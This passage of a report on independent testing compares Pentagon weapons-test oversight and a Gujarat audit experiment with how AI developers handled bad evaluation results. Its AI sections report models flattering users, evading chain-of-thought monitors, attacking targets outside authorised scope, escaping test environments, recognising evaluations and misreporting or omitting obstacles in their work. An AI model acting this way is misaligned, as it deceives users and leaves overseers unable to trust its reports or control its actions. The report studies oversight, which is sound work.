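By 1997 GAO was much more positive. It studied 13 weapons and found that DOT&E had generally pushed for more testing, more realism or better data, often against the wishes of the services' own testers. For the C-17 transport aircraft, DOT&E insisted on a test of mass parachute drops from planes flying close together. The test confirmed that there were safety limits on such drops, and the Army had still not approved the drops when GAO reported.

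The extra tests sometimes helped the developer. DOT&E made the Army test its new Apache helicopter, the AH-64D, alongside a company of the older model. GAO's figures show that the new model achieved 300 "instances of lethality" and made no attacks on its own side, while the older one achieved 75 and made 34 such attacks. This was strong evidence for the new helicopter, and it was more believable because the Army had not chosen the comparison.

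Independent reviewers can also find a failure in data the services already hold. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a targeting system for Navy helicopters that met its requirements when analysts averaged all the results. A fuller analysis, which DOT&E had pressed for, showed that the system fell significantly short in some of the conditions crews would face.

### Four decades of disappointing ratings

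Better testing has not led to a steady improvement in the weapons. DOT&E's annual reports give these ratings:

| Reports from | Rated effective | Rated suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2004 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Fiscal years 2016–24 | 89 of 167 (53%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The later figures leave out systems that DOT&E called partially effective or suitable, and the 2004 report counts only the systems that fell short. The drop in 2025 could also be partly due to chance. If each system still had a 48% chance of being rated suitable, three or fewer out of 13 would be rated suitable about 6% of the time. At the earlier rate for effectiveness, four or fewer out of 11 would be rated effective about 20% of the time.

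Other evidence suggests that poor systems commonly went into service, although the ratings alone don't show how many. In the *Director's Introduction* to the 2004 report, Thomas Christie, then head of DOT&E, wrote that more systems were reaching the field "despite being unsuitable as tested". Since 1983 the office had rated 36 of 126 systems less than suitable. A decade later, DOT&E's survey of programmes found that only 44% had met their reliability targets in the main test before fielding. Among those tested again after fielding, 57% met them.

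Some of those decisions were probably right, since an unreliable radio can still be better than the one it replaces. DOT&E has also found that some reliability targets were unnecessarily high. But it complained in its 2015 report that many programmes went into operational testing with serious faults that earlier tests had revealed and that were still unresolved.

Christie also reported that reliability was typically two to four times worse in operational tests than in developmental ones, and in some cases more than ten times worse. For example, a vehicle that averages 400 hours between breakdowns on the developer's track might average only 100 to 200 with ordinary crews. Someone who saw only the developer's figure would order too few spare parts and send units out expecting far fewer breakdowns than they would get.

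### Do independent testers cause delay?

The services have long complained that DOT&E takes up their time and money. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that it was hindering reform with unnecessary oversight and excessive demands for detail. The complaint is reasonable in principle, because a tester gets the blame if a bad weapon gets through testing but does not pay for an extra month of trials, so it has a motive to ask for too much testing.

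Studies have found less delay than the complaint implies. GAO's 2015 report covered 454 programmes that DOT&E had overseen in five years, and service officials named only 42 that had had significant disputes with it. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, and that three had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Settling two of these three, over the F-35 fighter and a new version of a Navy destroyer, added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. POGO treats GAO's findings as a refutation of the services, which goes too far because large costs did occur, though rarely.

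DOT&E made its own study of 115 programmes that had run at least six months late. Most had several causes of delay:

| Contributing cause | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Faults that testing revealed | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software, integration or quality control | 61 |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 |

In the delayed programmes DOT&E studied, problems in running the tests were never the only cause of delay. It concluded that fixing faults delays programmes and testing does not. DOT&E had an interest in that conclusion, although the Pentagon's acquisition office had worked on an earlier version of the study in 2011. The study also covered only delayed programmes, so it can't show how often testing delays programmes in general. But the distinction between testing and fixing faults is sound, because a programme manager who skips a test avoids the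 delay but leaves the fault in the system.

DOT&E found that programmes had longer delays when problems were discovered in operational tests than when they were discovered in developmental tests, presumably because a finished design is harder to change. This is an argument for involving the independent testers earlier. But GAO listed the testers' growing role in programmes' working groups among the trends that might make oversight harder.

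DOT&E sometimes asks for less. The Air Force wanted a new radar to average 720 hours between critical failures, because it hoped to run the radar for 30 days without one. But 30 days is 720 hours, and if failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through them without one is

P = e^(−720/720) = 0.37

A 90% chance of running for 30 days without a failure would have required an average of more than 6,800 hours between failures. DOT&E questioned whether the mission required 30 days without a failure, and the Air Force settled for an average of 495 hours.

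### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

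The size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office depends on whether one counts authorised posts or people working there. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or by 76%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that 94 people worked there before the order, so a reduction to about 45 would be roughly half. Civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

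In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), former senior defence officials said the order might speed up fielding but could remove an essential independent check. GAO then interviewed the staff who assess individual weapons. They had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and had lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults.

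DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished their tests and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office's limited oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for new weapons, is more worrying. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects, and its staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

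Hegseth defended taking more risk in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because soldiers who wait years for a new weapon have to fight with an old one. It would support fielding weapons sooner with their faults stated, as the Bureau of Ordnance did with the Mark 10 torpedo. It is a much weaker argument for cutting the staff who find the faults, because commanders can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured. However, as Defense News points out, GAO identified a danger, not an actual case of a bad weapon that got past testing.

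Congress has opposed the cuts. In its defence act for fiscal year 2026, it told the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In another measure, it demanded a report on the effects of the cuts, but the report was overdue and had not arrived by May 2026. GAO found in June that the office was analysing its own workload.

In summer 2026 the Pentagon took DOT&E's annual reports off its public website. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that the office's new director, Amy Henninger, gave the order. Only holders of a military access card can now log in to read the reports. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

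The danger is plausible for new reports, but it is a poor reason to remove old ones, which foreign governments have had years to copy. POGO found that the old reports were still available by direct link on 17 August, and then republished them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the staff cuts and answer their questions by 26 August. At the end of August the reports were still behind the login.

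### Who pays the auditor?

Nobody can say how American weapons would have turned out without DOT&E, because Congress left no comparable group of programmes outside the office's reach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that did have such a group.

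Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private audit firm each year to measure their emissions and send a report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

The economists and the regulator took 473 factories and put about half of them, at random, under new rules for two years:

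- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated some of the readings. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

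Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they had passed 88% of the factories that broke the limit (52 of every 59). Many of their false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, which is strong evidence that they already knew how to measure pollution. Factories under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

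The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the result, because the factories received them all together. Without back-checks, randomly assigned auditors might have been independent but put in little effort. With central payment alone, auditors might still have hoped for other business from the same factories.

### From smokestacks to weapons

The experiment is most relevant where testers know the truth and have a reason to hide it. Changing who paid the testers would have helped little at Newport, where staff believed their depth recorder. It might have made Oskar Wehr's TVA more candid about its net shots, because Wehr knew what they showed.

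A smokestack reading is also unusually easy to check, because it is a single number with a legal limit and a second team can repeat it in a day without asking the factory to explain how its machines work. Testers of a warship or fighter jet need the developer's software, spare parts, data and engineers. They may also need years to learn the system, so nobody could assign them at random from a large pool. Outside evaluators of AI models similarly depend on developers for access.

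A developer or programme office may still be able to decide what gets tested, even if it can't control the tester's conclusions. DOT&E's 2014 report describes a case involving a Pentagon centre that lends statisticians to weapons programmes. The statisticians designed a sound test of a destroyer's defences for the conditions they had been told to consider, but those conditions left out the area close to the ship. DOT&E thought this area was the most important, and that the test would have given a false impression of completeness. The power to reject a test plan guards against this problem in a way that random assignment and central payment of testers do not.

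The interests of whoever pays for the testing also matter. In Gujarat the money came from people who did not own the factories. DOT&E is funded through the Pentagon, which also buys the weapons and wants them soon. The 2025 order showed how quickly a secretary can shrink the office, even though Congress made it independent. DOT&E can also only report its findings, whereas Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory, which gave the worst polluters a reason to act on an honest reading.

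Back-checks would be the easiest part of the experiment to apply to weapons testing. Without repeating a whole trial, an outside team could check whether a developer's figures are honest and realistic by picking a few of its tests at random and running them again with ordinary crews. Such checks may become more valuable, because DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out plans to make more use of contractors' own test data and to break down the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. If developers' tests still overstate reliability by a factor of two to four, as they did in 2004, even a small random sample should reveal it.

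## What have AI developers done with damaging evaluation findings?

AI developers are usually the test owners for their own models, as the Bureau of Ordnance was for its torpedoes. But they publish far more about bad results than any wartime navy did, so outsiders can sometimes compare what the testers found with what the company did next. The best-documented cases come from two American companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude:

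| Release | Damaging finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off | Discounted, then withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Outside testers advised against releasing an early version | Repaired |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Dangerous hacking ability | Delayed, then released with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harder to monitor than its predecessor | Disclosed and accepted |
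| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in a government simulation | Disclosed in the full report, missing from the summary |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest and less careful about permission than its predecessor | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More often silent about obstacles to its work | Disclosed, partly repaired |

### An update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

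OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release a model update. The update had done well in automated evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other people's. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

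In OpenAI's defence, the warning was vague. Nobody had named sycophancy as the problem, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. A company that stopped for every misgiving would release very little. But OpenAI employed these testers to catch what the other tests miss, so good scores on those tests were a poor reason to set the testers' doubts aside. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, also thinks this was the biggest mistake.

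OpenAI's A/B tests were not an independent check on the update, because they used the same kind of user ratings that it had partly been trained on. Those thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

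By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the old version. By contrast, the Bureau of Ordnance took nearly eight months of war to announce the full depth error of the Mark 14 torpedo.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, so a mistaken release does less lasting harm. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't withdraw them, because anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI postponed such a release in July 2025 to do more safety tests. Aidan Clark, its head of research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025).

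After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over deception, unreliability and other bad behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then it had used its evaluations of deception mainly to track progress.

### Advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its *System Card* (2025), which came out with the finished model, according to Fortune (2025).

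Anthropic kept training the model after Apollo's test, judged from its own later tests that it had largely dealt with the problem, and released the improved version. Because the model changed after the warning, Anthropic seems to have acted on the advice rather than ignored it. However, Apollo did not test the finished model, so only Anthropic assessed whether the repair had worked. The German navy's depth spring also passed its developer's test, but it failed in later net shots.

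Anthropic was more cautious about another result, applying its next level of safeguards to Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model's abilities required them. When DE&S was similarly unsure about vibration in Ajax, it asked for more data and let soldiers keep using the vehicles.

### Two findings about GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make its systems more secure. GPT-6 Astra had not taken part in the break-in, but it was better at hacking than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

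In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra's hacking ability was "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a critical ability, both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests confirmed the rating, and that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

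OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain. But the result was easier to accept than a torpedo's depth error, because it also showed customers how powerful the product was.

The second, less favourable finding was that Astra's written reasoning revealed less than Sol's. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act, and a monitoring program can search it for signs of misconduct. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this in its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, the day of the launch. It released the model anyway because its evaluations showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in the first place.

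That argument is reasonable if the evaluations are sound. However, evaluators also read the chain of thought to judge whether a model's good behaviour in a test is genuine, so a less informative chain of thought weakens the evidence OpenAI relied on to accept it.

### A government test that disagreed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra before its release. In AISI's simulation, the model faced a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 60 of 499 runs (12%) Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into somebody else's software project. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly in the instructions, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

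In a similar test, OpenAI placed a forbidden shortcut near some very hard hacking problems. Sol seriously attempted the shortcut in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, tested much the same tendency and found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol.

*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's rate for Astra as 29.2%, compared with 12% in the system card. The difference may come from different sets of runs or ways of counting. Both figures are well above the zero in OpenAI's test.

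Astra's training may explain the disagreement. OpenAI did not train the model on copies of its shortcut test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to resist the kinds of temptation OpenAI anticipated but not those AISI devised.

OpenAI (2026) had pointed out in August that outside testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, and that such tests don't show how it behaves in ordinary public use. This caveat applies to AISI's figures, because AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block unauthorised hacking. But it doesn't explain why the two tests disagreed, because OpenAI had also run its shortcut test without active safeguards.

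OpenAI disclosed AISI's findings at some length in the system card but discounted them in the launch-day summary. The summary doesn't mention AISI, and one of its seven points is that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Anyone who read only the summary would have got too favourable a picture, much like the minister who read that Ajax was "demonstrably safe to operate".

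OpenAI had other evidence for its claim. It simulated 54,218 coding tasks taken from its staff's work, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the flags were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. Astra's rate would still mean about 630 serious flags per million tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, sensibly concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested but may not respect its limits everywhere. OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card on 9 September, six days after the release.

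AISI's second figure was more useful to customers than the first, because they could avoid most of the unauthorised attacks by stating a task's limits explicitly. But OpenAI's customers had to find the figure deep in a long technical document, whereas the Bureau sent its captains a notice about the Mark 10.

### One model shelved, the next released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, the Wall Street Journal's Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet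 the bar", Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of a bad result, and Zeff calls such decisions rare. It also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let deception block a release. The model wrote better than earlier ones and could complete harder tasks without help, so withholding it was a real loss. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable, so it gave up only one version's improvements for a short time. The same decision would be much harder for a navy with one type of torpedo, because it would have no other to use.

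The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. Businesses that use the model through other software may need to write such instructions themselves.

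Failing to mention an obstacle resembles the dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1. The fault in GPT-6.2 was presumably milder, but an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the standard that OpenAI applied to check this.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's further findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had already been harder to monitor than Sol. Comparing every model mainly with the one before it risks normalising deviance as NASA did, though two releases are too few to show that this is happening at OpenAI.

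Meanwhile, the models are becoming more capable. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in.

### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a whole set of tests, as Newport's recorder did. Models can recognise a test from many clues. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

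When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting, the model's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo said that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because of Astra's evaluation awareness and because Apollo had only three days for its tests.

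A simple model shows what Apollo was worried about. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't recognise a test, always behaves well when it does, and recognises a share a of tests. The measured rate is then

measured rate = m × (1 − a)

If a is 50.6%, the true rate would be about double the measured one. Astra's 0.17% would become 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's rate. Evaluation awareness would hardly matter here if this doubling were its only effect.

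But the calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the model is no more likely to recognise a test in situations where it would otherwise misbehave, although an obvious temptation makes a test look artificial. If Astra recognised 99% of those situations as tests, its true rate of misbehaviour would be 100 times the measured one. The second is that whenever a model recognises a test, its chain of thought shows it. OpenAI found that Astra could do much more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, so it may recognise some tests without writing that down.

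OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. Its simulation of coding work starts from real tasks, and Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than a zero score on a test that uses an artificial temptation, though it also depends on the chain of thought to reveal awareness.

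Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In AISI's hacking simulation, Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that the environment might not be real, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced the attacks. The attacks would be much less worrying if Astra made them only when it correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting.

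Evaluation awareness gives developers a convenient reason to dismiss almost any bad result, since the model may have thought the test was a game. The objection is legitimate only if developers apply it equally to good results. OpenAI did so in the revised system card, where it wrote that evaluations in which a model reasons about its graders can be treated like evaluations the model saw during training.

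### Right once or right every time?

Reliability scores can mislead even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Most benchmarks pose each question once and report the percentage of correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average for these five fell to 86%.

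The drop means that the models got many questions right on one try and wrong on another, since repeating the questions would not lower the score of a model that always failed the same few. The models were wrong about 3% of the time on a single try, but they failed at least once on about one question in seven. Independent errors could produce a gap of this size after five tries, since 0.97⁵ is about 0.86.

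Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst matters more to someone who uses a model every day. If a model has a 97% chance of succeeding at each task, a person who gives it one task a day has only a 40% chance of going 30 days without an error.

The researchers built these questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the set is not typical of everyday work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

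One danger for AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make the agent do something harmful. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have an 88% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, gave attackers 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated that they would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27% against Sol. OpenAI published both its own result and Gray Swan's, so a careful reader could see the improvement and the remaining risk.

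With dangerous abilities, the most a system can do matters more, and a test can underestimate it. AISI found that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. Developers don't always test their most powerful setting. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the Pro version of GPT-5, which applies extra computing power in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong guide. OpenAI may have been right, but only tests of the Pro version could have confirmed it.

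### What stays inside the company

Other developers have published much less for outsiders to examine. Fortune reported in May 2025 that Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for publishing reports on their latest models late or not at all. A late report prevents outsiders from checking whether the company discounted a bad result before people start to use the model, though the delay itself doesn't show that it did.

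Meta and Anthropic have both reported that models got out of their closed test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The same article reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's Sol.

OpenAI responded that August by pausing some of its work, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic may have been right, since a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But an outsider who can't inspect those safeguards can't easily tell whether the company is justifiably confident or is discounting damaging findings.

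Even less evidence is available for xAI and the Chinese developers. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking, but that finding isn't evidence of what its developer does with a bad result.

Companies can also avoid bad results by leaving little time to find them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days for safety tests that had once taken months. More than a year later, Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that short tests were still a problem for at least some outside groups.

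As with weapons, nobody can calculate from these cases how often AI developers discount damaging findings, because outsiders mainly see what companies choose to publish or employees leak. OpenAI appears in most of the cases here partly because it has published so much, so counting cases would make more open companies look worse. Embedded assessors and new disclosure laws may let outsiders see more.

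The GPT-4o update also shows that damaging findings are likely to stay hidden when users cannot see the problem themselves. Users could see the model's flattery within days, and OpenAI then explained that its testers had raised doubts. If the testers had instead noticed the model deliberately doing poor work on rare occasions, which users could not see, the company might never have had to explain anything.

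## Who controls the results of AI evaluations now?

In late 2026 the company that builds an AI model still chooses and runs most of the tests, holds the data, and decides whether to release the model and how much to publish. Some outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and laws in California and the European Union require some disclosure. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but the outside evaluators can't, and neither can the British and American government institutes that test models.

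### The company's own rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the evaluation results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he appoints then decides, and may accept the remaining risk against the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information about it. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra rather than release it, and needed nobody else's agreement for either choice.

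The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework gives this job to councils within Google rather than to a named official, so an outsider can't easily tell who could overrule them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. Anthropic can therefore call the industry's total risk unacceptable and still proceed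 because its own share is small.

Marginal risk is reasonable to consider, since stopping one of many similar models may protect nobody. But ten companies could each add a tenth of an unacceptable risk and all make the same argument. To guard against this, Version 3.0 required both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve any decision that rested partly on marginal risk. Anthropic has since changed some of its governance rules, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

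### Faster by a factor of two?

The August report also announced a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, explains the threshold in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She writes that a model crosses it if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and if AI, rather than extra computing power, is plausibly the cause.

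In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor of just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

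Anthropic could sincerely have believed both versions, but only the private one showed how close the judgement was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

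Better measurement did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR later put the rate of progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), so the answer also depends on whether the rule counts the whole acceleration or only AI's share. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

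Anthropic wrote this rule, measures its own progress against it and decides what its terms mean. Oskar Wehr's torpedo institute had similar freedom because it set its own military requirements. But in Anthropic's case, METR could read the private version and publish its disagreement.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company and can see some of its internal information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm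 Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The loss of the veto is a real change, because even an unused veto may lead an evaluator who knows about it to write more gently. On 20 October METR published a review carried out under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or remove any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes.

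In May, METR (2026) published a review that found inadequate evidence for Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it.

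The right to redact can leave outsiders with conclusions they can't check. METR's work on the speed of research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, and included about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers, which is plausible for a report about how quickly a company improves its models.

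That work began in August under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so it may not show what "narrow" redactions will mean in future. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers of such a notice at least know that something is missing, which they could not tell from silence in Dye's model of disclosure.

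### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular set of questions:

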